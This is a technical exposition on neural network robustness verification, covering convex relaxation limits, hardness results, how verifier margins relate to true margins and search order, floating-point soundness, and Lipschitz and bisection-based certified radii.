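Salman and colleagues ran two experiments with their large-scale linear programs, which give the best bounds available to any method that relaxes each ReLU separately. One experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an allowed change can make it misclassify. The reference values came from an exact solver limited to an hour per problem. The rows below are for MNIST handwritten digits and networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

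| Training | ε | True robust error | Upper bound, best separate relaxation | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For certification | 0.4 | 83.2% | 83.6% | 87.9% |

In the first three rows, the enormous extra computation closed only part of the gap. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that applying duality to the original problem gives the same bound as applying it to the relaxed one, so doing so can't overcome the barrier. The barrier applies to methods that relax each neuron separately, so splitting, joint constraints and semidefinite relaxations can overcome it.

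Their other experiment measured input distance. For ten images from each dataset, they searched for the largest radius that the relaxation could certify and the smallest at which PGD found a counterexample. On MNIST, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for those trained for certification. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. These ratios compare input distances, so they can't be read as ratios of margins.

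Chiu and Zhang later tested networks from that study against changes up to a given Euclidean length, the radius. They averaged the lower and attack bounds on the margin over 90 problems, pairing each of ten images with its nine wrong labels. As the radius grew, the linear methods' bounds fell far below the attack bound, while their semidefinite bounds stayed close to it until the attack bound reached zero. They also tried to certify 1,000 images. On the network trained on attacked images, 774 withstood PGD at radius 1.0. Of these, the best linear program certified 209, α,β-CROWN certified 672 with a limit of 300 seconds, and the tightest semidefinite method certified 762. At radius 1.5, 471 images withstood PGD, and the three methods certified 11, 248 and 411 respectively.

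More recent verifiers can still have large slack on regions of this shape. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues tested several on the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage that PGD could not break, followed by the percentage that each method certified:

| Network | Not broken by PGD | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of layer norms | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 29% | 32.5% |
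| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |

β-CROWN is α-CROWN with splitting. The largest network, ConvLarge, has about 65,000 neurons, and splitting hardly helped there within the time allowed. A much cruder method did far better. It multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change to its input, which limits how fast the network's output can vary. This took 1.2 seconds in total, compared with 289 seconds per image for β-CROWN.

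However, Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to keep that product small, which favors the crude method. The results also don't apply to regions that limit each coordinate separately, where one-line relaxations work much better. In another test on 90 problems, the average α-CROWN margin fell rapidly as the radius grew, especially on ConvLarge, while SDP-CROWN's stayed closer to the attack bound.

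*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports individual margins for one image of the digit 8, computed with two versions of a semidefinite verifier. The looser version has fewer constraints. Across the nine wrong digits, the tighter version's margins were 0.17 to 0.40 higher. Neither version's margin can exceed the true one, so the looser margin for each digit falls below the true margin by at least that difference. For the digit 2, the looser version left the case undecided with a margin of −0.04, while the tighter version proved it with a margin of 0.18. The margin against 1 was smaller than the margin against 3 with the looser version (0.14 and 0.21) but larger with the tighter one (0.47 and 0.44).

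### Why training matters

Two of the MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues tested at ε = 0.1 have similar error rates on unaltered images, 3.3% and 4.1%. The relaxation can certify only that robust error is at most 61.6% on the network trained on attacked images, but its bound is within three percentage points of the exact value on the network trained for certification. Training on attacked images lowers the loss at inputs that an attack finds, but it does not directly tighten the relaxation. Certified training optimizes the verifier's bound, so it favors weights for which that bound is tight.

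The exact solver also finished within its time limit on every network trained for certification in this comparison, but not on the others. At large ε, however, this training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and the network trained for ε = 0.4 misclassifies 68% of them.

A relaxation can be tight even when some ReLUs are unstable. Zhu and colleagues point out that the slack is zero whenever the relaxation's optimal solution is one the real network can produce. They construct a small two-input classifier for which even parallel-line bounds give the exact margin at every sample of one class, although some neurons are unstable. Their training method penalizes the difference between the relaxed solution and the values the real network computes from the same input.

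Interval bounds are often loose, but Salman and colleagues note that networks trained with them had achieved the best verified accuracy at the time. This would be impossible if the bounds were as loose on those networks as on ordinary ones.

Small slack under one relaxation doesn't guarantee small slack under another. Maleki and Adibi tested an MNIST network trained with a semidefinite bound. A linear verifier certified 14% of images, a different semidefinite verifier certified 22%, and the two together certified 36%. Attacks showed that at most 48% could be certified. Part of the semidefinite verifier's shortfall came from runs that failed to converge. Slack also depends on the shape and size of the input region. Chiu and Zhang tested a network trained to be certifiable when each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1. At a Euclidean radius of 1.5, the network resisted PGD on 505 of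 1,000 images, but the best linear program certified only 23.

### What computational hardness rules out

Exact verification is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can determine the sign of m* for every network and region in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This limit concerns the worst case, so exact methods can still be fast on particular kinds of network, as the solver was on those trained for certification.

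Networks with few inputs and few layers are one such kind. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a method that lists all the linear pieces of a network and solves a linear program on each. With d inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most n neurons per layer, its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the problem's size. For two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the method solves on the order of 10,000 linear programs. It is infeasible for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels.

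Froese and colleagues also prove that this method is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. Keeping only one of the two quantities small doesn't make the problem easy. Even with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited.

Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Any such approximation, however loose, would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already NP-hard. The same holds for the minimum, since negating the output turns one into the other.

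Their construction also rules out a fixed limit on a fast verifier's slack. It turns a graph into a network with one hidden layer, whose highest output is a known number K if the graph contains a certain group of mutually connected nodes, and at most K − 1 otherwise. Multiplying the output by 1,000 separates the two cases by at least 1,000, so a fast verifier whose slack always stayed below 1,000 could solve the graph problem. The same argument works for any other limit.

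Weng and colleagues proved an earlier result about the input distance, measured in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to the input). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee, for every network with n neurons, that the true distance is at most (1 − o(1)) ln n times its certified lower bound, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growth with n and doesn't set a limit at any particular size.

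This result doesn't directly limit the gap between the computed and true margins, and it doesn't cover other ways of measuring change, weaker guarantees or typical networks. On small networks where Weng and colleagues could compare their fast bounds with exact input distances, the exact distances were only 2 to 3 times as large as the bounds.

### What relaxations can express

A relaxation may be unable to give the exact answer however long the solver runs, because it has discarded the necessary information. The relevant question is whether the relaxation can exactly bound at least one network that computes a given function.

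*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the triangle relaxation and DeepPoly can handle every convex piecewise linear function of one variable in this sense, while intervals can't. Relaxations that treat several neurons together can handle all piecewise linear functions of one variable.

Mao and colleagues report that methods that relax neurons separately can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂), a simple function of two variables, so rewriting the network can't solve the problem. But verification often needs only the correct sign of the margin. For example, the triangle relaxation's upper bound of 1.5 is loose, but it still proves that the maximum stays below 2.

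Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxations are also incomplete, and the program Lean has checked their formal proof. In their example, the first layers map a square of inputs onto a set of hidden values (u₁, u₂) consisting of a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two line segments that extend its sides to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over that set is 1. The function is 0 at (1, 1), which is outside the set but halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex set that contains those two points also contains (1, 1). Even a relaxation that describes all the neurons in each layer jointly, and as tightly as convexity allows, therefore reports at most 0.

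Multiplying the output weights by 100 raises the slack to at least 100. Treating several layers together doesn't help either if they make up only a fixed fraction of the network, because layers that pass their inputs through unchanged can be inserted until no group of that size connects the two important parts. A relaxation covering all layers at once would be exact, but it would have to describe the network's entire input–output behavior.

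These results show only that some networks, not necessarily most, have arbitrarily large slack. For joint relaxations, rewriting the network can in principle reduce the slack. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing that range. It remains an open question whether one can find useful rewritten networks without that knowledge.

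## What the sign, size and order of the margin guarantee

A positive verifier margin p̂ proves that the property holds, but there is no fixed limit on how far p̂ can fall below the true margin m*. A network can therefore satisfy the property everywhere and still have a very negative p̂. For the same reason, when two problems are compared, the one with the lower p̂ may not have the lower m*.

### What the sign proves

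A positive p̂ proves that every input in the region has a pointwise margin of at least p̂, which is stronger than the property itself. Suppose a verifier returns 0.3 for the cat picture, whose own pointwise margin is 2.1. The "cat" score is then at least 0.3 higher than every other score on every image in the region. The 0.3 is only a lower bound on m*, which could be anything from 0.3 to 2.1.

A negative p̂ limits how badly the network could violate the property. If an output must stay below 5 and p̂ is −0.4, the output never exceeds 5.4 on the region, which may be good enough if small overshoots are harmless. The negative p̂ doesn't show that the output ever reaches 5. If p̂ is exactly zero, the only possible violation is a tie, where f equals zero.

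Maleki and Adibi sort inputs by the signs of the true margin and the computed bound. Their bound has the opposite sign, because it limits how far a wrong class could overtake the right one. In terms of p̂, the four cases are:

| | p̂ positive | p̂ zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| m* positive | Property holds, and p̂ proves it | Property holds, but p̂ doesn't prove it |
| m* zero or negative | Impossible | Property fails, but p̂ doesn't prove it |

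They call the inputs in the top right cell false negatives and describe them as unobservable, since p̂ alone can't separate the two cells on the right. The share of inputs with a positive p̂ is therefore only a lower bound on the share that is truly robust. Running several verifiers can raise this bound, because the highest of several valid margins is also valid, and it can save time. In the MNIST experiment where two verifiers together certified more images than either did alone, running the faster one first took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slower one by itself.

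A proposed counterexample x̂ proves a violation only if the real network violates the property at x̂. When Bunel and colleagues compared solvers, they didn't count a problem as solved if the solver returned an invalid counterexample, even if a real one existed. A spurious x̂ also doesn't prove that the region is free of counterexamples. In the five-neuron example, the triangle program proposes a spurious x̂, but the region contains real counterexamples.

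### When a lower margin means a lower true margin

For any two problems A and B, the true margin is the verifier margin plus the slack. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

m*_A − m*_B = (p̂_A − p̂_B) + (slack_A − slack_B).

Suppose A has the lower p̂. Then A also has the lower m* exactly when slack_A − slack_B is less than p̂_B − p̂_A. For example, if the verifier margins are −3 for A and −1 for B, A has the lower m* exactly when its slack is less than B's slack plus 2.

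We can apply this condition if we know a limit on A's slack. If that slack is at most S, then m*_A is at most p̂_A + S, so A has the lower true margin whenever p̂_B exceeds p̂_A by more than S. As the previous section explained, no fast verifier can guarantee such a limit for all networks unless P = NP. For a single problem, however, an attack provides a limit by giving an upper bound U_A on m*_A. If U_A is less than p̂_B, A has the lower true margin.

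This test can never order two open subproblems in branch and bound. A subproblem is open because p̂ is zero or less and no one has found a counterexample in it, so its U is still positive. Its true margin could lie anywhere from p̂ to U, a range that contains zero. The ranges of any two open subproblems therefore overlap, and these bounds can't show which has the lower true margin. Ranking open subproblems by p̂ assumes that their slacks are similar.

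Verifier designers also have little reason to make bounds tight where such a search needs them to be. Chiu and Zhang argue that a relaxation only has to be tight while the attack bound is positive, because once that bound reaches zero there is nothing left to certify. This makes sense for proving properties, but ranking subproblems also requires informative values where the property fails, including where no attack has yet found the violation.

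### The two halves of the five-neuron example

The five-neuron example shows how the order can be wrong. The network computes f(x) = 1 − 1.1·ReLU(x). The other four neurons are two copies of ReLU(x + ½), with weights 10 and −10, and two copies of ReLU(x − ½), with weights 4 and −4, so each pair cancels. Splitting ReLU(x) by the sign of its input divides the region at x = 0.

On the left half, from −1 to 0, f is always 1. ReLU(x) and both copies of ReLU(x − ½) output zero, so only the copies of ReLU(x + ½) are unstable. Their inputs range from −0.5 to 0.5, which makes the upper line 0.5(x + 1). The triangle program minimizes

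1 + 10·ReLU(x + ½) − 5(x + 1),

which is lowest at x = −½, where it equals −1.5.

On the right half, from 0 to 1, f falls from 1 to −0.1. The copies of ReLU(x + ½) are now stable and cancel, which leaves only the copies of ReLU(x − ½) unstable. Their upper line is 0.5x, so the program minimizes

1 − 1.1x + 4·ReLU(x − ½) − 2x,

which is lowest at x = ½, where it equals −0.55.

| Half | True margin | Triangle program | DeepPoly | Intervals |
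|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (property holds) | 1 | −1.5 | −4 | −4 |
| Right (property fails) | −0.1 | −0.55 | −2.1 | −12.1 |

The triangle program gives a lower p̂ to the left half, which contains no violation, so a search that picks the lower p̂ would go left. Its proposed counterexamples are spurious in both halves, with f equal to 1 on the left and 0.45 on the right. The slack is 2.5 on the left and 0.45 on the right, a difference of 2.05, while the left verifier margin is lower by only 0.95. DeepPoly also orders the halves incorrectly. Only interval arithmetic, the loosest of the three, orders them correctly.

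Interval arithmetic gets the order right by luck. It never cancels the copies of ReLU(x + ½), even when they are stable, and this lowers the margin by 10 times the width of their output range. That range is 0.5 wide on the left and 1 wide on the right, so the margin drops by 5 on the left and 10 on the right, wherever the violation is. Replacing −1.1·ReLU(x) with −1.1·ReLU(−x) moves the violation to the left half and makes the right half safe. Interval arithmetic then orders the halves wrongly, with margins of −5.1 on the left and −11 on the right, while the triangle program orders them correctly, with −2.05 and 0.

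Changing the weights can also reverse the order without changing the function. If the copies of ReLU(x + ½) have weights w and −w, the triangle margin of the left half is 1 − w/4, while that of the right half stays at −0.55. The order is right only for w below 6.2. At w = 400, the left half has a margin of −99, even though the network outputs exactly 1 there.

A tighter verifier has less slack on every problem, but the order of the margins depends on the difference between slacks. Replacing intervals with the triangle program lowers the slack from 5 to 2.5 on the left half, which is safe, and from 12 to 0.45 on the right half, which is violated. The safe half now has the larger slack, which hurts the ranking, whereas the larger slack on the violated half had helped it.

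A tight enough verifier does guarantee the order. If every slack is at most S, the verifier correctly orders any two problems whose true margins differ by more than S. Here the true margins differ by 1.1, so slacks of up to 1 on both halves would have preserved the order. Until a verifier is that tight, tightening it may make the ranking better or worse. Tightening can also change the order on real networks. When Maleki and Adibi added constraints to their semidefinite verifier, the margins against the wrong digits 1 and 3 swapped order, so at least one of the two versions must have ranked them wrongly.

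### The monotonicity argument

The best-developed argument for trusting the order comes from two related search methods, Oliva and Olive. For Oliva, Zhang and colleagues assume that the verifier is monotone, meaning that if one output region lies inside another, its over-approximation also lies inside the other's. From this they infer that p̂ is correlated with the network's real output region, and that a real counterexample is more likely when p̂ is more negative.

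Olive reuses the search tree from one network to verify a slightly altered version of it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, state the same assumption for the output regions of two different networks and draw the same conclusion. They also derive the proposition that a subproblem that refines another, meaning that it adds sign constraints, has a p̂ at least as high as the other's.

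The proposition compares a subproblem with its ancestors, but a search has to choose between subproblems on different branches, such as the two children of one split, where neither refines the other. In the example, the triangle margin of the whole region is −3.525, and both halves have higher triangle margins, as the proposition requires. This would still be true if the two halves' values were swapped. The true margin of the whole region equals the lower of the two halves' true margins, but monotonicity doesn't identify which half has the lower one.

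Greater depth in the tree doesn't establish the order either. The proposition equates refinement with having more constraints, which is correct only along a single branch. When the right half is split again at x = ½, interval arithmetic gives −4.55 and −7.1 for the pieces. Both are lower than the −4 of the left half, which is one level closer to the root.

The assumption is stronger than the proposition because it concerns output regions, which can be nested even when the input regions are not. In the example, the left half produces only the output 1, and the right half produces every output from −0.1 to 1. The left half's output region lies inside the right half's, so a monotone verifier would have to give the left half a p̂ at least as high as the right half's. The triangle program and DeepPoly both give it a lower p̂, so neither satisfies the assumption in this form.

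Intervals satisfy this condition for these two halves but not for different networks. Suppose a second network has weights of 20 and −20 on the copies of ReLU(x + ½), and −1 in place of −1.1. Its outputs range from 0 to 1, inside the original range of −0.1 to 1, yet its interval margin is −32, compared with −17.1 for the original. A verifier computes its enclosure from the weights and the neurons' ranges, so two networks with almost the same outputs can get very different enclosures.

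The order may still be informative in practice. Two children of one split come from the same network and share most of their unstable neurons, so their slacks may be similar. But a split can also stabilize different neurons on each side, as it does in the example, where the remaining unstable neurons have weights of size 10 on the left and 4 on the right. The monotonicity assumption doesn't determine which effect is larger in trained networks, so this has to be tested empirically.

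Even without any correlation, it makes sense to work on the subproblem with the lowest p̂, because the bound for the whole region can't rise until that subproblem's bound does. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on that verifier, explains that when the tool divides a region into pieces, it uses the lowest of their bounds as the final certificate. In the example, the triangle program's certificate after the split is −1.5, which comes from the left half. Refining that half can raise the certificate but won't find the counterexample, because the left half is safe.

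### Is there evidence of a correlation?

Fukuda and colleagues also assert that p̂ is correlated with m*, but neither they nor the two papers on Oliva and Olive report a measured correlation. They test their search orders by how quickly their tools solve problems, which is indirect evidence because the orders also use depth. The greedy version of Olive ranks subproblems by depth first and uses p̂ only to break ties.

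Measuring the correlation between p̂ and m* directly should be feasible on small networks. An exact solver could compute m* for every subproblem in a search tree, and a rank correlation would show how well the two orders agree. Comparing only the subproblems open at each step would be most useful, because the search chooses among these. A correlation across all subproblems could be high merely because p̂ separates easy cases from hard ones.

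The nearest existing results do not show that larger verifier margins belong to more robust cases. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a verifier with exact enumeration on a tiny instance whose input region has 256 corners. The verdicts agreed in all 24 combinations of input and radius, so the sign of the verifier's margin was reliable there, while a check based on sampling and attacks missed one violation. Ngnawé and colleagues found correlations between the pointwise margin at one input and the input distance, but these are not evidence about p̂.

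A score can be useful for ordering work even when it guarantees nothing. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, report that robust and non-robust inputs differ significantly in a quantity they call the Delta-value. They used it to expose a network's weaknesses after checking relatively few inputs. Picking the most robust of 31 MNIST networks this way was 108 times faster than verifying every network on the complete test set. Ranking by p̂ could be useful in the same way, but they didn't test this.

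### Why margins from different networks are hard to compare

Multiplying f by a positive number rescales m*, p̂ and the slack by the same factor, so no sign or verdict changes. For example, multiplying all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer by 10 leaves each input's label unchanged but turns a margin of −0.5 into −5. A lower margin on one network than on another may therefore reflect only the scale of the scores.

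Within one network and one property, multiplying every margin by the same positive factor doesn't change the order of the subproblems. The scores that guide ABONN and Oliva combine p̂ with depth, which has its own scale, so they use the ratio p̂/p̂_min, where p̂_min is the lowest verifier margin. If the lowest margin is −2.7, then margins of −2.65 and −2.52 give ratios of about 0.98 and 0.93, and multiplying f by ten doesn't change these ratios.

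In the balanced version of Olive, this correction is incomplete because Zhang and colleagues take p̂_min from the search tree of the original network but p̂ from the altered network. If the alteration halved all the outputs, the ratios would halve too, and depth would have more weight in the score.

Dividing by p̂_min also can't correct for units when a property combines several conditions. Suppose a controller must keep a minimum distance from an obstacle and keep an angle below a limit, so that f is the smaller of the two margins. In subproblem A, p̂ is −0.2 because of the distance, in meters, and in subproblem B it is lower, at −0.5, because of the angle, in degrees. Measuring the distance in centimeters changes A's margin to −20, which is lower than B's. The property is the same, but a search guided by p̂ would visit the subproblems in a different order.

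### Rounding errors near zero

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format (float32) and rounds after each operation. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding occurs both when the verifier computes its bound and when the network runs. So even a verifier that calculates p̂ without error can be wrong about the deployed network.

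If rounding changes f by at most δ at every input in the region, the deployed network's margin is at least m* − δ, which is at least p̂ − δ. A p̂ greater than δ therefore proves the property for the deployed network too. If p̂ is positive but smaller than δ, it does not prove the property for the deployed network, though the property may still hold because m* may exceed δ.

Murray tested whether slack gives enough protection in practice, using a verifier that takes the pointwise margin at the center and subtracts ε times a constant that limits how fast the margin can change. Other researchers had formally verified this tool, and it computes its bound in exact fractions, so any false proof had to come from rounding in the network. A search found 30 false proofs for each of three image classifiers, but only for input changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual sizes, between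 0.141 and 0.3, an attack restricted to real image files found none.

The outcome was different when Murray deliberately added a large constant to each network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in float32 it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the attack found an image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, the attack refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

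Slack absorbs ordinary rounding errors in ordinary networks, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish these networks from the altered ones. Murray therefore computes a limit on the rounding error across the whole region and requires the margin to exceed it. This requirement lowered the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Running the network once more at higher precision raised the CIFAR-10 share to 27.5%.

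Accounting for rounding can reduce the share of inputs verified much more for methods that follow each neuron. Murray also tested a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors, using smaller input regions. Accounting for float32 rounding lowered the share it verified on CIFAR-10 from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though his settings undercount the rounding. DeepPoly adds an error term for every multiplication, and these terms build up through the layers, whereas Murray's method subtracts a single correction at the output.

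Many leading tools do not correct for rounding error. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA and nnenum assume exact arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations but not in the network's.

Even an allowance for rounding may not cover every machine that runs the network. Floating-point sums depend on precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, evaluated left to right, is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound the exact output and still fail to bound what a deployed network computes. They tested verifiers including DeepPoly and versions of CROWN on networks designed to exploit such differences, and every verifier missed at least some of the resulting violations.

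Checking the program that actually runs would avoid the problem in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the usual formats for exchanging networks hide details such as the number type. General-purpose software verifiers take these details into account, but they don't scale well to large networks and seem to give many incorrect results in some settings. Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. For instance, if a machine always adds the terms in the same known order, a verifier can use the same order, precision and rounding rules, and its bound then covers the deployed network.

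## From output margin to the size of input change that breaks the property

Attackers and noisy sensors change a network's input, so for many purposes the distance from an input to the nearest violation matters more than the output margin. The margin at a point does not determine this distance. In the five-neuron example, f equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = −1, but the nearest violation, at x = 10/11, is 0.909 away from 0 and 1.909 away from −1. Converting a margin to a distance requires either a limit on how fast f can fall or several runs of the verifier on regions of different sizes.

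### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

Suppose that f changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. Such an L is called a Lipschitz constant of f. Let m be the pointwise margin at x₀, and let x′ be any violation. Since f is zero or less at x′, it must fall by at least m between the two inputs, so

m ≤ f(x₀) − f(x′) ≤ L·‖x′ − x₀‖,

where f(x) is short for f(N(x)) and ‖x′ − x₀‖ is the size of the change. Dividing by L shows that the input distance is at least m/L.

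*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) used slopes near an input to give the first formal guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the argument with a double cone. The graph of f must stay between two lines through (x₀, m) with slopes L and −L, and the lower line reaches zero at distance m/L from x₀.

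In the example, the steepest slope is 1.1. From x = 0, the guaranteed distance is 1/1.1 = 0.909, which is exact because f falls at its steepest rate all the way to the violation. From x = −1, the guaranteed distance is again 0.909, less than half the true distance, because f is flat between x = −1 and x = 0.

L depends on how we measure the input change. If the slopes of f in two input coordinates are 3 and −4, then changing each coordinate by up to ε can lower f by up to 7ε, while a change of Euclidean length ε can lower it by at most 5ε. A margin of 1 therefore guarantees a distance of at least 1/7 when we measure the largest coordinate change, and at least 1/5 when we measure Euclidean length.

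For a classifier, one can apply the argument to the gap between the correct class and each wrong class and keep the smallest distance. A simpler method uses one L for the whole list of scores, but it guarantees only a distance of m/(√2·L), as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If an input change of size ε lowers the correct score by a and raises a wrong score by b, then a² + b² is at most (Lε)², so a + b is at most √2·Lε, with the maximum at a = b. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out that limiting each score's change separately would give a factor of 2 instead of √2.

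### Why a loose slope bound weakens the guarantee

Computing the smallest valid L for a deep network is NP-hard, so tools use an upper bound. If that bound is twice as large as necessary, the guaranteed distance is half as large as it could be.

The upper bound that takes the least computation is the crude one described earlier, the product of the layers' constants, where a layer's constant is the most it can stretch a change to its input. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate a linear layer's constant by starting from a random vector and repeatedly applying the layer's matrix and its transpose, rescaling each time. For parallel branches whose outputs are summed, they add the constants instead of multiplying them.

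The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's own constant because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave positive inputs unchanged. In the five-neuron example, adding up the terms' steepest slopes gives 1.1 + 10 + 10 + 4 + 4 = 29.1, so the guaranteed distance from x = 0 is only 0.034.

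Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on a small image classifier. After ordinary training, the computed L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The true steepest slope may be higher, in which case L overestimates it by less. The median guaranteed distance was 0.012, but an attack needed a median change of 0.97. When they trained the network to have large margins relative to L, the ratio fell to 1.42 and the median guaranteed distance rose to 1.02. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) notes that the guarantee can be loose even with an exact L, because L describes the worst case and the network may be less steep near the input in question.

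One remedy is to bound the slope only within some radius R of x₀. The guaranteed distance is then the smaller of m/L and R, because this L may not bound the slope farther out. Weng, Zhang and colleagues' CLEVER method estimates the local L from slopes at randomly sampled inputs. It doesn't give a certificate, because the samples may miss the steepest point.

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced alongside the parallel-line verifier Fast-Lin, computes an upper bound, L, on the network's slope. It uses the ranges of the hidden neurons to identify the unstable ReLUs and lets each of them have a slope of either 0 or 1. In the example with R = 0.5, only ReLU(x) is unstable and the other terms cancel, so L is 1.1 and the guaranteed distance is 0.5, the limit set by R. With R = 1, all five neurons are unstable, so L rises to 1.1 + 10 + 4 = 15.1 and the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.066.

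### Searching for the largest certified radius

A verifier can also bound the input distance without computing L. Let p̂(r) be the verifier's margin on the region of radius r around x₀. If p̂(r) is positive, the property holds throughout that region, so the input distance is greater than r. The certified radius, the largest r for which the verifier can prove this, is a lower bound on the input distance, so the nearest violation may be farther away.

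The usual way to find the certified radius is bisection. One starts with a radius where p̂ is positive and a larger one where it isn't, runs the verifier halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the sign changes. For the triangle program in the five-neuron example, starting from 0 and 1 around x = 0, the first five tests are:

| Radius tested | True margin | Triangle margin | Radius now known to lie between |
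|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | −1.39 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.31 | −0.24 | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 0.59375 | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.5625 and 0.59375 |

This example is small enough to solve exactly. Up to r = 0.5, the copies of ReLU(x + ½) and ReLU(x − ½) are stable and cancel, so p̂ equals the true margin, 1 − 1.1r. Beyond that they become unstable, and the three upper lines, multiplied by their weights, add up to −(7.55 + 1.5/r)(x + r). The program minimizes

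1 − (7.55 + 1.5/r)(x + r) + 10·ReLU(x + ½) + 4·ReLU(x − ½).

For r between 0.5 and about 0.61, the minimum is at x = ½, which gives

p̂(r) = 5.725 − 7.55r − 0.75/r.

This reaches zero at r ≈ 0.590, about 65% of the true input distance of 0.909. The true margin at that radius is still 0.35.

The same calculation gives certified radii of 0.588 for DeepPoly, 0.531 for parallel lines and 0.047 for intervals. DeepPoly's radius is almost the same as the triangle program's, although at r = 1 DeepPoly's margin is −4.0 and the triangle program's is −3.525. The magnitude of a negative p̂ on a large region is therefore a poor guide to how small the region must be for the verifier to succeed.

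For a classifier, Weng and colleagues run a separate search for each wrong class and keep the smallest radius. The search needs few verifier runs. For example, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) searches from 10⁻¹² to 100 with 12 halvings on a logarithmic scale, which narrows the radius to within about 0.8%.

### What bisection assumes

Bisection relies on p̂ staying at or below zero as the radius grows, once it has dropped that far. The true margin always does this, because a larger region contains every input in the smaller one. But a verifier's margin can become positive again, because the slack can shrink as the radius grows.

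Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, prove that with interval bounds, p̂ changes continuously and never rises as the input ranges widen, provided the activation functions are continuous and never decrease, as with ReLU. Under these conditions, widening the input ranges cannot narrow the ranges at later layers. If p̂ is zero over a range of radii, they take the smallest. A root-finding method faster than bisection usually finds this radius in two to four iterations.

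*Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) proves a similar result for the triangle program on networks with one hidden layer. Shrinking the input region never worsens the bound, as long as each neuron's new range lies inside its old one.

DeepPoly can break the assumption because the slope of its lower line for a neuron can change abruptly as the neuron's range changes. For example, the function f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) never falls below 0.5. Around x = 0, for radii r between 1 and 2, DeepPoly gives the outer ReLU a lower line of slope 1, so p̂ is 1.5 − r. From r = 2 onward it uses slope 0, and p̂ jumps back up to 0.5. DeepPoly therefore fails for radii from 1.5 up to 2 but succeeds from 2 onward. A bisection that fails at 1.75 never tests a larger radius and ends just below 1.5.

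If monotonicity fails, the search can miss a larger certified radius, but the radius it reports is still a valid lower bound because the verifier returned a positive p̂ there.

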